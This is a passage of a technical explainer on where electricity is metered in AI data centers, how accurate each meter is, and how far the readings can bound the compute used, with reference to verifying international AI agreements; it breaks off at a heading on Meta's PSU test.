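# Measuring electricity in AI data centers, from the utility meter to the GPU sensor, and what it shows about compute

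## Where is electricity measured in an AI data center, and how does it relate to compute?

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run large AI models, and the networking, storage and cooling equipment they need. Electricity reaches the chips through a series of transformers, switchboards and panels, and most stages have a meter. Utilities meter electricity to bill their customers and to keep the grid in balance. Data center operators meter it to keep circuits within their ratings and to find waste.

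Because computation consumes electricity, researchers in AI governance have also proposed that an outside party could compare meter readings with what an operator declares about its compute, the amount of computation its chips carried out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists power meters and similar sensors among six largely independent ways to check whether states follow rules on large-scale AI. How much such a check could establish depends on what each meter records and what happens to the electricity after it passes the meter.

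### The path from the grid to the chip

Power enters the site at the point of interconnection, where the site's electrical system joins the utility's. The revenue meter, which the utility uses for billing and normally owns, is at or near this point. It measures all the grid electricity the site uses, including power for chips, cooling and lighting, and losses in the site's own wiring. Transmission voltage is far too high to feed directly into a meter, so instrument transformers first scale down the voltage and current, each adding a small error.

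A substation then lowers the voltage. In a typical facility, according to Electrical Engineering Portal, power next passes through medium-voltage switchgear, a second set of transformers, low-voltage switchboards, the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), distribution units and panels, and finally the outlet strips in the racks. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt (MW) site where Meta runs about 83,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs. The site has five buildings of about 30 MW each. Each building has four halls, and each hall has three main switchboards, the large panels that take power from the facility's transformers.

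One of Meta's main switchboards can carry about 3 MW. Planners set aside 2.7 MW for computing equipment and 0.3 MW for cooling and other machinery, although the machinery briefly exceeded its estimate at times in summer. The operator's meter on the main switchboard measures both loads together, so the operator needs separate meters on the cooling equipment to subtract its load.

In many data centers a UPS comes next. Its batteries or flywheels carry the load for seconds to minutes while backup generators start, according to IEEE's *Data Center Power*. The computing equipment's load is traditionally measured at the UPS output. Better Buildings Solution Center's *Data Center Metering and Resource Guide* (2017), written for a US Department of Energy efficiency program, recommends measuring there for basic metering but notes that this counts losses in the transformers and cables between the UPS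 and the servers as server use.

Below the main switchboard, Meta's power passes through intermediate switchboards to the power panels. One panel can supply up to 197.5 kilowatts (kW), enough for four of the site's GPU racks at the planned 49.2 kW each. Other facilities use a room-level power distribution unit (PDU) at this stage. TestGuy's *Data Center Power Distribution Basics* describes it as a cabinet that combines a transformer, circuit breakers and a meter. Remote panels then distribute its power to the racks. A reading at this stage covers a group of racks and leaves out the building's cooling plant. Meta's panels also feed some cooling, however, because the site has no chilled-water supply for its servers and places small liquid-cooling racks next to the GPU racks.

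Inside the rack, a power distribution unit (PDU) divides the supply among the servers and often meters it. The power supply unit (PSU) converts alternating current to direct current and reports its own power. In Meta's racks, the PSU provides the main rack-level reading. This reading covers 36 GPUs and their processors, network cards, switches and fans, plus a conversion loss of about 4 percent.

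The last measurement point before the computation itself is the GPU board, where a sensor measures the power of the chip and its memory. Operators can read the value through NVIDIA's software library NVML, the command-line tool nvidia-smi, which builds on NVML, or the cluster monitoring software DCGM. GPUs typically account for more than 70 percent of a rack's power at Meta, but for much less of the site's. At the 960 watts per GPU that Meta first planned for, 83,000 GPUs draw about 80 MW, a little over half of the site's 150 MW. Network switches alone take 8 to 9 percent.

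In a colocation facility, a company places its own servers in space it rents from the data center's owner. The landlord controls the switchboards and power panels, while the tenant controls the servers and their readings. Some facilities now distribute high-voltage direct current, which removes several conversion steps and the points where operators used to meter them.

### Power, energy and the time between readings

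Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, in watts. Energy is power added up over time, in joules (one watt for one second) or kilowatt-hours (3.6 million joules). The distinction matters for compute because operations also add up over time. A cluster that draws 100 MW for a month can do about 700 times as much work as one that draws the same power for an hour.

An accumulating meter adds up energy continuously, like a car's odometer, so monthly readings give each month's total consumption, however much the load varied. A sampled reading, like a speedometer's, gives the power at one moment or the average over a short window. The energy used between samples has to be estimated, usually by assuming the load held steady. According to the Better Buildings guide, utility and switchgear meters accumulate, whereas the displays on UPS units and PDUs show instantaneous values.

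At Meta, a metering chip inside the power supply unit (PSU) sends a value every 100 milliseconds, a processor averages these values over one second, and the monitoring system logs the average every few seconds. In one benchmark run, the engineers took a reading every three seconds. If each reading is a one-second average, the record misses two of every three seconds. This is harmless when the load is steady, but if the load fluctuates, the logged values may not be representative.

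Power demand from AI training fluctuates because the GPUs working on a model all compute at the same time and then all exchange results, so their power rises and falls together. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a guideline from the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, warns of large loads whose demand can swing by tens or hundreds of megawatts within seconds or minutes.

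A meter's accuracy and its time resolution are separate, and improving one does not improve the other. For example, a cluster might alternate between 120 MW for thirty seconds and 80 MW for thirty seconds. A very accurate revenue meter that stores one energy total every fifteen minutes would record 25 MWh each time, exactly as it would for a cluster running at a constant 100 MW, so its record can't show the swing. A sensor with a 3 percent error on the same supply, logged every three seconds, would show both power levels clearly, though neither would be exactly right. If that sensor were logged only once a minute, it would sample the same half of the cycle each time. If that were the 120 MW half, it would report about 120 MW throughout and overstate the energy by about a fifth.

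According to a July 2025 NERC white paper, few large loads had high-speed recorders at the grid connection, and grid operators struggled to explain some past disturbances because they lacked data. Eubanks (2025) presented the paper to Missouri's utility regulator in *Corrected Surrebuttal Testimony of Claire M. Eubanks, P.E*, and adds that the Missouri utility Evergy has since begun to require high-speed monitors at its large customers' sites.

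### From joules to operations

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Engineers call it a FLOP when the numbers are in floating-point format, the computer's version of scientific notation. Every chip carries out operations by switching transistors, which turns electrical energy into heat, so a fixed amount of energy allows only a limited number of operations.

Energy per operation is what a chip uses over some period divided by the operations it performs in that period. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second while drawing 1,000 watts spends one trillionth of a joule, a picojoule, on each. The number of operations is then the metered energy, times the share of it that reaches the chips, divided by the energy per operation:

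N = f × E ÷ e

The number of operations is N = fE/e, where E is the energy that passed the meter, f is the share that reached the chips, and e is the average energy per operation. For example, if the revenue meter records 100 megawatt-hours and half of that reaches chips that use one picojoule per operation, the chips perform 1.8 × 10^23 operations. An outsider who does not know f can set it to 1, its maximum, and get 3.6 × 10^23. If the outsider also uses the lowest e the chips can achieve, the result is an upper limit on the number of operations the metered energy could have supported.

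Baker and colleagues write the same relation as a sum over time, multiplying the chip's power at each moment by its efficiency e at that moment, because e varies. Part of a chip's power goes into arithmetic, part into moving data to and from memory, and part is lost to leakage whether or not the chip is working. The energy used per arithmetic operation depends on the number format and, to a lesser degree, on the values of the numbers. Raising the clock speed increases the operation rate proportionally but increases power by a larger proportion.

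In Meta's planning simulations of model training, cutting the GB200's power limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts lowered performance by 5 percent and power by 16.7 percent, so each unit of work took about 12 percent less energy. Two clusters with the same chips, training job and total energy use could therefore differ by about a seventh in the work they did. Accounting for that difference would require a second measurement, such as the power level at which the chips ran, because even a better meter would record only the energy total.

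The share f is uncertain too. Engineers usually describe a site's overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and power distribution use 0.2 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour the equipment uses. Knowing the PUE removes only part of the uncertainty in f, because computing equipment includes the processors, switches and storage around the GPUs.

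Electricity use gives an upper limit on the number of operations but no useful lower limit, because GPUs draw power even while they wait for data. To smooth the power swings of training, Meta's engineers wrote software that fills the pauses with dummy calculations, which can use up to 800 watts per GPU and contribute nothing to the model. These count as hardware operations, which are all the operations the chip carries out. Model operations are the smaller number that training or using the model strictly requires. The two counts often differ even without dummy calculations, because training software often recomputes an intermediate result when that is faster than fetching it from memory. N in the formula counts hardware operations, whereas AI developers often declare model operations for a training run.

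Another way to estimate the number of operations performed is to multiply the number of chips, the hours they ran, their peak rate and their utilization. The peak rate is the number of operations per second that the manufacturer publishes for ideal conditions, and utilization is the share of that rate the chips achieved on average. Electricity readings help with this estimate too, though more crudely, by showing how many chips were switched on and for how long. Utilization is the least certain of these figures. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, hardware and software. They conclude that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from analog measurements, including power.

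### Accuracy, time resolution, coverage and custody

Four properties determine how useful a reading is as evidence about compute. The first is accuracy, or how far the reading may be from the true power or energy at that point. As a rough guide, Better Buildings lists utility meters as accurate to within 1 percent and UPS and PDU meters to within a few percent. An instrument's purpose also affects its error. Meta's PSUs consistently overstate rack power, and the engineers suspect the margin is deliberate, since a reading that is too low could let a circuit overload.

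Time resolution is how often a new value becomes available and how much time each value covers. Both the instrument and the logging system limit it. For example, Meta's monitoring network polls critical equipment at most once every three seconds, even if the sensor updates faster.

Coverage describes which electricity a reading includes and which bypasses it. Grid meters now miss more of it because a data center can take power from generators behind the meter, which share its grid connection or feed it directly without using the grid. Utility Dive reports an estimate by the research firm Cleanview that about 30 percent of planned US data center capacity is intended to use such sources. Backup power also bypasses the grid meter, for shorter periods. Henry's *Large Load Risk* reports that on July 22, 2026, numerous data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup supplies after a transmission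 line fault, taking roughly 3,000 MW off the grid. Servers that kept running through the switch went on computing while the load at their revenue meters fell. Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of deliberate bypasses, such as a hidden cable or an unmetered generator, which inspectors would have to look for on site. E omits any energy that reaches the chips without passing through the meter, so the ceiling on operations no longer holds.

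Custody, meaning who owns the meter, who maintains it and who could alter its record, tends to get worse as readings are taken closer to the chip. Baker and colleagues think a few standard meters may be enough to measure a whole site, but putting an outsider's own meter on each GPU could mean redesigning servers to fit thousands of devices between the chips and their power supplies. Metering close to the chip reduces the error from other equipment, but for now it mostly means relying on sensors that the operator controls. Developers of new sites can plan for some of this in advance. In February 2026, NEMA, the US association of electrical equipment manufacturers, published *Technical Considerations for Electricity Metering in Data Center Applications*, a guide that covers both meters and submeters.

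| Layer | Accuracy | Time resolution | Coverage | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue meter at the grid connection | High | Coarse record, but the total has no gaps | Whole site, except power from behind the meter or from backup supplies | Utility |
| Main switchboard | High to moderate, depending on the meter | Medium; often accumulating | A section of the building, usually with some cooling | Operator |
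| Power panel or room PDU | Moderate | Medium; often sampled | A group of racks | Operator, or the landlord in a colocation facility |
| Rack PDU | Moderate | Medium | The servers in one rack | Operator or tenant |
| PSU | Moderate, with a tendency to read high at Meta's site | Fine inside the unit, coarser in the log | One rack or server, including conversion losses | Operator or tenant |
| GPU board sensor | Uneven between chip models | Fine, with possible gaps | The GPU and its memory only | Operator or tenant, through the chip maker's sensor and software |

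## How accurate are the meters at the grid connection and the switchgear, and what do they leave out?

A modern electronic revenue meter samples the voltage on the supply conductors and the current through them many times in each cycle of the alternating current. It multiplies each pair of samples to get the power at that instant, then adds up the results to calculate energy. Older mechanical meters also measure total energy but don't record when the customer used it. Electronic meters do, as Parker, Boyd and colleagues (2015) explain in *Metering Best Practices*, a guide for US federal agencies. They store the average power over successive intervals, commonly 15 minutes each.

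### Instrument transformers

Two kinds of instrument transformer connect the supply to the meter. A current transformer is usually an iron ring around the conductor, with a coil wound on the ring. The current in the conductor induces a much smaller current in the coil, in a fixed ratio. A voltage transformer reduces the voltage, also in a fixed ratio.

*High Performance Computing Data Center Metering Protocol* (Wenning and MacDonald, 2010) describes the metering at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which receives electricity at 161 kilovolts. At that voltage, a 150 MW load would draw about 540 amperes through each of the three supply conductors. Current transformers with a ratio of 600 to 5 would reduce the current to 4.5 amperes, and voltage transformers with a ratio of 1,400 to 1 would reduce the voltage to 115 volts. The meter would measure about 890 watts, and the utility would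 multiply its reading by 168,000.

Any error in a transformer's ratio passes straight into the total. If a current transformer delivers 0.3 percent too little current, the meter records 0.3 percent too little energy. If a technician enters the wrong multiplier, the whole record is wrong by the same factor, however accurate the meter is. Transformers also shift the current or voltage slightly in time. This causes little error when the two rise and fall together, as they nearly do with modern server power supplies, and more when one lags behind the other.

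### Accuracy classes

An accuracy class is the percentage error that a standard permits under specified test conditions. In the United States, ANSI C12.20 defines classes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for electronic meters, and its international counterpart, IEC 62053-22, defines classes 0.1S, 0.2S and 0.5S. The S means that the limits extend down to very low currents. A class 0.2S meter may err by up to 0.2 percent of its reading when the current is at least 5 percent of its rated value, and by up to 0.4 percent between 1 and 5 percent. Both limits assume that current and voltage are in step.

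Instrument transformers have their own accuracy classes. Under IEEE C57.13, the US standard, a class 0.3 current transformer may err by 0.3 percent at its rated current and by 0.6 percent at a tenth of that current. This can matter at an AI campus that opens in stages, because engineers size current transformers for the planned load. If the first building draws a tenth of that load, the permitted error is twice what it will be when the campus is full.

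### Combining the errors

Suppose a site has a class 0.2 meter and class 0.3 current and voltage transformers. If all three err by the maximum in the same direction, the reading is off by 0.8 percent. This is unlikely if the errors are independent, and engineers then combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.2² + 0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.47 percent

A site that draws a constant 150 MW uses 324 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 90 days. An error of 0.47 percent is about 1.5 GWh, or ten hours of the site's operation, and the worst-case error of 0.8 percent is 2.6 GWh.

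The total error can exceed the lower figure, 0.47 percent. If each error is equally likely to lie anywhere within its permitted range, the total stays within that figure about nine times in ten. A three-phase supply normally has a current transformer and a voltage transformer for each phase, and if their errors are independent, they partly cancel, which would reduce the combined error to about 0.32 percent. But transformers from the same production batch may all err in the same direction, and then their errors don't cancel. The error also grows when a current transformer is lightly loaded. At a tenth of its rated current, the combined error in the example rises from 0.47 to 0.7 percent.

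A more accurate meter would reduce the combined error in the example only slightly, because most of that error comes from the transformers. Accuenergy's *Data Center Metering* advertises a class 0.1S meter for data center mains and switchgear. Replacing the example's class 0.2 meter with one of these would reduce the combined error from 0.47 to 0.44 percent.

Metering for longer does not improve accuracy much, because calibration errors are mostly constant. A meter that reads 0.3 percent high in the first week of a training run will probably still read about 0.3 percent high in the twelfth. A comparison of two months at one site is more accurate than either month's total, since nearly the same error affects both.

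### What billing intervals hide

Longer billing intervals show less detail about how the load varies, but the energy total is the same. At Oak Ridge, the utility recorded the laboratory's use every half hour. *M&V Guidelines* (Traber, Greenberg and colleagues), a US federal addendum on verifying energy savings in data centers, counts readings every 15, 30 or 60 minutes as continuous measurement.

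At 150 MW, a site uses 37.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) in 15 minutes. If its load drops to 90 MW for five of those minutes, the meter records 32.5 MWh, an average of 130 MW. A steady 130 MW load or a complete two-minute shutdown would produce the same reading, so an interval total can't show both how far the load fell and for how long. A one-second drop to 90 MW changes the total by less than 0.05 percent, too little to distinguish from ordinary changes in the cooling load.

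Ninety days of 15-minute data contain 8,640 values, enough to show when a large cluster came into service or that a training run stopped for an afternoon. They can't show the rapid power swings of AI training or which building the power went to. Many electronic meters can store values every one or five minutes instead, but even a one-minute average hides fluctuations that last a few seconds.

### Submeters at the switchgear and in the building

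Operators install their own meters, called submeters, on the medium-voltage switchgear, the main switchboards and the feeders to individual buildings. Medium-voltage equipment needs both voltage and current transformers, so a good submeter there can be about as accurate as the revenue meter. At the 480 volts common in US switchboards, a meter can usually take the voltage directly, so only the current transformer adds to the meter's own error.

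The Better Buildings Solution Center lists solid-state meters as accurate to 0.2 to 0.5 percent of the reading, and portable ones to 0.5 to 2 percent. These figures are for the meter alone, and a 0.5 percent meter with a 1 percent current sensor has a combined error of about 1.1 percent. Sensors that open to fit around an existing conductor usually have larger errors than closed rings, but they are easier to add later. Installers still normally have to switch off the circuit to work safely, and in a data center that may mean waiting for the yearly maintenance shutdown.

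Submeters had no standards of their own until NEMA (2020) announced the first ones for certifying their accuracy. A NEMA committee developed them over three years from the ANSI C12 rules for utility meters. They cover single meters and complete systems, including sensors and communications equipment. Facilitiesnet's *NEMA Standard Aims to Raise Accuracy of Submeters* (2022) reported a separate standard for the current sensors. The accuracy standard in NEMA's *Electrical Submeter* (2025) covers alternating-current submeters rated up to 1,000 volts, which includes those on a 480-volt switchboard but not those on medium-voltage switchgear.

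Manufacturers may state accuracy as a percentage of the reading or of the meter's full scale, and Parker and colleagues warn that the two differ at low load. On one of Meta's 3 MW switchboards, a meter accurate to 1 percent of full scale could be wrong by 30 kW at any load, which is 1 percent of the load at 3 MW and 3 percent at 1 MW.

Installation faults can cause larger errors than the meter itself. The Better Buildings Solution Center recommends connecting a portable meter to the same circuit and comparing its reading with the value on the operator's screen. The comparison reveals nearly any mistake in wiring, setup or data transmission, but mistakes in converting power to energy need a separate test. Portable meters are accurate only to 0.5 to 2 percent, so the method finds large faults but cannot confirm that a class 0.2 meter is within its limits. Wenning and MacDonald add that operators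 often overlook the need to recalibrate sensors.

### The Green Grid's three levels

Submeters make it possible to calculate a facility's power usage effectiveness (PUE). The Green Grid, an industry consortium that develops efficiency measures for data centers, defines three levels of PUE measurement.

| Level | Where operators meter the computing load | Other meters | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
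| 1, basic | Output of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) | Utility meter for the whole facility | Mostly by hand, at least monthly |
| 2, intermediate | Far enough along the supply to count losses in the power distribution units (PDUs) as overhead | Chilled-water plant and ventilation fans | Mostly automatic |
| 3, advanced | Every stage down to the computing equipment | Individual chillers, pumps and fans, and the cooling and lighting of support rooms | Automatic, with accumulated energy |

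Many UPS displays show only power, so an operator who reads one once a month and multiplies the result by the hours in the month assumes that the load stayed constant. The Better Buildings Solution Center considers the accuracy of Level 1 results relatively low because the load varies and staff make mistakes when they copy readings by hand. Level 3 avoids both problems, though its results are still only as accurate as its meters.

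Traber and colleagues argue that whole-facility measurement suits data centers better than offices, because data centers have steadier loads and their subsystems are more likely to have meters. The comparison is reasonable over a month, but it fits AI training poorly over shorter periods. S&P Global (2026) quotes analysts who call AI training's load profiles "volatile, spiky".

### Separating cooling and lighting from computing

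Measuring the electricity used for cooling separately from that used for computing is simplest when a data center has its own building and its chillers, pumps and fans have their own electrical panels, which an operator can meter. In older or shared buildings, the panels often supply a mixture of equipment.

At Oak Ridge, 13 main meters covered the building that houses the supercomputers. In one winter month they recorded 9.3 million kWh, about 11 percent of which passed through two panels with mixed loads. The main meters could not separate the two computer rooms from the rest of the building, so Wenning and MacDonald needed readings from 56 of the building's roughly 100 meters, along with estimates of the remaining losses.

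When several buildings share a cooling plant, electricity meters alone can't show which building used the cooling, so operators measure heat with a flow meter and a pair of temperature sensors on the chilled-water pipes. The flow multiplied by the temperature difference gives the heat the water carries away. Operators multiply that heat by the electricity the plant uses per unit of cooling to estimate each building's share of the plant's electricity. At Oak Ridge this ratio varied from 0.62 to 0.85 kWh per ton-hour (a ton-hour is 3.5 kWh of heat), depending on the weather. The Better Buildings Solution Center lists liquid flow meters with errors of 0.3 to 5 percent, so a building's calculated share can be much less accurate than the plant's electricity reading.

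Some equipment can be counted as either cooling or computing. Two of Oak Ridge's supercomputers had a large fan in each cabinet, and together these fans used about 7.5 percent of the electricity for their computer room. Moving the fans from one category to the other changed the result by more than any meter's error.

Operators usually estimate small loads instead of metering them. Sartor (2018), in *Practical Considerations for Metering Data Centers*, suggests estimating lighting, generator heaters, and losses in transformers and cables. Oak Ridge estimated its lighting energy from the number of fixtures, their power and the hours they were on. According to the Better Buildings Solution Center, lighting is usually less than 1 percent of a data center's energy, so a 20 percent error in the estimate changes the total by less than 0.2 percent.

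Losses in the electrical equipment are larger than the revenue meter's error, and the assumption made about them could matter more than the meter in an estimate of compute. Oak Ridge assumed losses of 1 or 2 percent for circuits with only a transformer, and 7 percent for circuits that also had a UPS. The Better Buildings Solution Center uses 10 percent for all distribution losses when the only reading is at the UPS output. Manufacturers' efficiency figures may not give the actual loss because, as Traber and colleagues point out, they often apply to a single operating condition. On a computing load of 100 MW, an uncertainty of three percentage points is 3 MW, or 6.5 GWh over 90 days, about four times the meter's 1.5 GWh error in the earlier example.

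### Subtracting one reading from another

If a load has no meter of its own, an operator can find it by subtracting the loads that do from the total. Oak Ridge did this for its three older chillers, adding seven meters together and subtracting two that measured air-conditioning units on another floor. The difference is smaller than the total, but the errors of both readings remain in it. If they are independent, they combine as before:

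error of (A − B) = √((error of A)² + (error of B)²)

Suppose the revenue meter records 324 GWh, with an error of 1.5 GWh, and submeters on the cooling and other building equipment record 54 GWh, with an error of 2 percent, or 1.1 GWh. Subtracting leaves 270 GWh for the computing equipment, with a combined error of 1.9 GWh, or 0.7 percent. That is only slightly worse than the revenue meter's error of about 0.5 percent.

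Suppose the submeters are on the computing equipment instead. They record 270 GWh with an error of 1 percent, or 2.7 GWh. The difference of 54 GWh has an error of 3.1 GWh, or almost 6 percent. This percentage is much higher than the error of either meter, which is at most 1 percent, because the difference is small compared with the two readings.

The same effect limits how well an outsider could search for undeclared equipment by comparing a site's total with the sum of its submeters. An error of 3.1 GWh over 90 days corresponds to a constant load of 1.4 MW. Meta's site draws about 1.8 kW per GPU, including cooling and everything else, so 1.4 MW could run about 800 of its 83,000 GPUs. Comparing these meters could not reliably reveal that many undeclared GPUs. The uncertainty would shrink if many submeters shared the load and had independent errors, because high and low readings would partly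 cancel. Inspectors could also compare the readings at a time when they had confirmed what was running, and then correct for the constant part of the discrepancy.

Over short periods, the accuracy of meter comparisons depends on clocks as well as calibration. The Better Buildings Solution Center notes that monitoring systems in one building often have different timestamps. If the submeters' clock runs a minute behind the main meter's and the load falls by 60 MW near the end of an interval, the two records differ by up to 1 MWh. Over 15 minutes, that difference looks like a separate, nonexistent load of 4 MW. It almost disappears in a monthly total.

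### On-site generation, batteries and second feeds

The errors above apply only to electricity that passes through the meter. Suppose the 150 MW site gets 30 MW from an on-site generator, so the revenue meter records 120 MW. Over 90 days the meter records 259 GWh, probably to within about 1.2 GWh, and misses the generator's 65 GWh. The missing amount is about fifty times the meter's error, and a more accurate meter would not reduce it. An outsider who relied on the revenue meter would set the upper limit on operations a fifth too low.

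Operators can fit generators with the same kinds of meters and transformers that utilities use, and add the readings to the grid total. Fuel records provide a rougher check. Gas meters generally measure volume, and Parker and colleagues explain that the energy in a given volume varies with the gas's composition, temperature and pressure. The generator converts only part of that energy into electricity, and the share depends on the machine and its load.

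Batteries mainly affect when energy is metered. If a battery charges from the grid, the revenue meter counts the energy when it enters the battery, not when the computers use it, and the total includes what the battery loses as heat. If the battery charges from an on-site generator, the energy never passes through the utility's meter. Thomas, in *Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis by the research firm Cleanview, notes that AI training loads can change faster than gas engines or turbines can follow, so developers add batteries that respond within milliseconds. Meta's planned site in Bowling Green, Ohio, will have batteries that can deliver 339 MW and store 678 MWh, enough for two hours at full power. Batteries this large could keep big swings in computing load from showing up on any meter on their supply side.

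A site may have more than one grid connection. Three independent transmission lines supply Oak Ridge's substation, for example. Where a utility meters each line separately, an outsider would need every meter's record to get the total. Cooling can also come from outside the site. In winter, Oak Ridge's building received some of its chilled water from a neighboring complex, whose meters recorded the electricity used to cool it. The building's meters therefore understated its cooling energy, but they recorded all the electricity that reached the computers.

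### How many AI data centers generate their own power

Thomas identified planned on-site generation from permits, company filings and satellite images. In mid-2026 he counted 59 US data centers that planned a combined 90 gigawatts (GW), more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity. An earlier edition, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, counted 46 data centers and 56 GW in February, about 30 percent of planned capacity at the time. The share fell because total planned capacity grew faster than planned on-site generation.

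Only about 2 GW of this capacity was operating in mid-2026, at four projects. The two Colossus sites near Memphis, which belong to Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had 1,498 MW. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, had 360 MW, and a Vantage data center in Virginia had 132 MW. Another 1.1 GW was under construction, and 60 percent of the planned capacity was only announced or in early planning. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, operating capacity had nearly doubled between the June report and October 2026, which would put it at just under 4 GW.

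Other counts also show that most of the capacity does not exist yet, but they differ on how much developers plan to build. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported in March that BloombergNEF had counted 2 GW of on-site gas generation operating worldwide and about 114 GW in planning across 115 projects, almost 90 percent of which are in the United States. Martos (2026), in *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, counted 189 GW of US gas capacity in development for data centers. Her total, from Global Energy Monitor, includes any plant that mainly serves data centers, whether or not it is behind the meter. She doubts how much of it developers will build, since more than half of the projects tied to data centers have not named a turbine or engine manufacturer. S&P Global counts 180 GW of power supplies planned alongside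 data centers and expects about 50 GW within five years.

Estimates of the capacity under construction vary even more. Thomas found 1.1 GW of power equipment under construction, and another 7.8 GW planned for 2027 at sites where construction of the data center was under way. Martos counts 16.9 GW of gas capacity under construction for data centers. Estimates of how much electricity utility meters miss depend on which definition is used, and only capacity in operation affects today's readings.

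National estimates, like utility records, can leave out electricity generated on site. According to *Study*, a news article in The Vanguard USA on research led by Harvard, 403 large US data centers used about 82 terawatt-hours between May 2024 and April 2025, not counting power from plants built on site. The facilities averaged 40 MW, much smaller than the campuses where on-site generation is now concentrated.

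Some sites will switch arrangements. At Meta's planned data center in El Paso, Texas, 366 MW of gas generators will run separately from the grid for the first five years, and the local utility may connect them afterward. In Abilene, the developer is using gas turbines for large training runs until the full grid connection is ready, and can then keep them as backup. During such a change, the energy recorded by the revenue meter would rise even if the chips did no more work.

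## How accurate are power readings at the rack?

A meter at the rack records electricity whether it comes from the grid, an on-site generator or a battery. It excludes the building's chillers and lighting, which removes much of the uncertainty about the share of measured energy that reaches the chips. But metering every rack takes many devices (Meta's site has about 2,300 GPU racks), and these usually have larger errors than a revenue meter.

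Operators get rack readings from metered PDUs, PSUs, and power panel sensors that measure several racks together. According to the 2023 paper *WattScope*, data center servers generally report their power over standard network protocols, so most operators can collect some rack data without installing anything.

### Metered PDUs

A metered PDU samples voltage and current much as a revenue meter does. Manufacturers claim errors of 1 percent or less for today's models. Raritan's *Technical Specifications* for one PX4 model list an accuracy of ±0.5 percent for power and accumulated energy, at the input and at every outlet, so an operator could read each server separately. Raritan claims ±1 percent for a PX3 model in *Technical Specifications / Engineering Submittals* (2025). HPE and Eaton also claim 1 percent for their metered PDUs, and both cite class 1 of the international metering standards.

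Older equipment may be less accurate. An undated article in the trade magazine Mission Critical compared several PDU specification sheets and found stated errors from 1 percent to more than 5 percent. For a constant load of 1 MW at 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 5 percent error amounts to about $57,000 a year, so colocation tenants who pay for metered electricity have a reason to check the meter's accuracy.

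All these figures are manufacturers' claims, and some are for units much smaller than an AI rack needs. Raritan's PX4 can supply at most 3.8 kilovolt-amperes (kVA), and for modern servers 1 kVA is nearly equal to 1 kilowatt (kW). HPE's larger unit can supply 22 kVA, so a 49.2 kW rack like Meta's would need three.

Independent tests are scarce. The closest thing to one comes from the Swiss university EPFL, whose Kuma cluster has 84 servers with four NVIDIA H100 GPUs each. Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026, *Green500*) measured the cluster's power twice for the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency. In 2024 they used the power distribution units (PDUs) in its ten racks, which sampled the supply 4,000 times a second and reported each rack's power once a second. In 2025 they put portable power meters on the four electrical rails that feed the compute racks. Both times,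 80 of the servers ran HPL, a standard test that solves a large system of linear equations.

| | 2024, rack PDUs | 2025, power meters on the rails |
|---|---|---|
| Average power | 274.4 kW | 291.9 kW |
| Energy | 31.2 kWh | 32.3 kWh |
| Speed (10^15 operations per second) | 11.95 | 12.31 |

With the GPUs at their full 700 watts, the power meters recorded 6.4 percent more power than the PDUs. Richart and colleagues give three reasons. The rails also fed cooling fans and some network equipment that the PDU readings did not cover. Summing one PDU value per second gives a slightly different energy total from summing thousands of samples per second. The software that combined the PDU readings introduced noise, which the researchers confirmed by comparing the two kinds of record.

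Part of the difference was probably real, because the cluster had changed. Before the second measurement, the researchers found that some GPUs were overheating and slowing down, and the vendor replaced their faulty thermal pads. The cluster then ran the test 3 percent faster, which would normally take more power. The 6.4 percent difference is therefore a poor estimate of the PDUs' error and does not show that they were less accurate than their manufacturer claimed.

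The test also shows that clock errors matter in short measurements. The power meters had no network connection, so the researchers set their clocks by hand from a laptop, and two of the four clocks were about two seconds behind. That was about half a percent of the run, which lasted less than seven minutes. The researchers corrected the error afterward by matching small variations in the supply frequency, which are identical on every rail.

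Readings from PDUs and PSUs can also check each other. *Evaluating the Energy Measurements of the IBM POWER9 On-Chip Controller* (2023) reports that on one IBM server, the power leaving the PDU outlets closely matched the power its PSUs reported taking in. Two other power figures for the server also agreed, but the researchers did not count this as evidence of accuracy because both might have come from the same sensors. Two monitoring systems on any rack could agree for the same reason.

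### What PSUs report

In a conventional rack, each server has its own PSUs. In the Open Rack design, which Meta and other companies share through the Open Compute Project, the PSUs sit together on a shelf and supply direct current to the whole rack. Keyhani, Shapiro and colleagues (2022), in *Open Rack V3 48V PSU Specification*, set out what such a unit must measure. It has an output of 3 kW, and its reading of input power must meet these limits:

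| Load, as a share of full output | Permitted error in input power |
|---|---|
| 20 to 100 percent | ±3 percent |
| 10 to 20 percent | ±5 percent |
| Below 10 percent | ±25 watts |

The same specification allows errors of 1 percent in voltage, 1 percent in current and 0.01 in power factor, the ratio of real power to the product of voltage and current. If all three errors were in the same direction, the power reading would be off by about 3 percent, the same as the limit in the table. The limits are much looser at low loads. The reading for a unit supplying 200 watts could be off by 25 watts, more than a tenth, so readings from a nearly idle rack are a poor guide to its power use.

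These are design requirements, not test results. They also may not apply to Meta's GB200 racks, which use a high-power version of the design that supports up to 140 kW per rack, according to a Meta quote in sysdesign-wiki's *ORv3 (Open Rack v3 HPR)*.

The PSU must also report its output, but the two readings are not accurate enough for an operator to find the conversion loss by subtracting output from input. At full load and 97 percent efficiency, which is within the specification, the unit takes in 3,093 watts and loses 93 of them. The input reading may be wrong by 93 watts and the output reading by 60, for a combined error of about 110 watts if the errors are independent. That is more than the loss itself, so the unit's tested efficiency gives a better estimate of the loss.

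### Meta's test of its PSU readings

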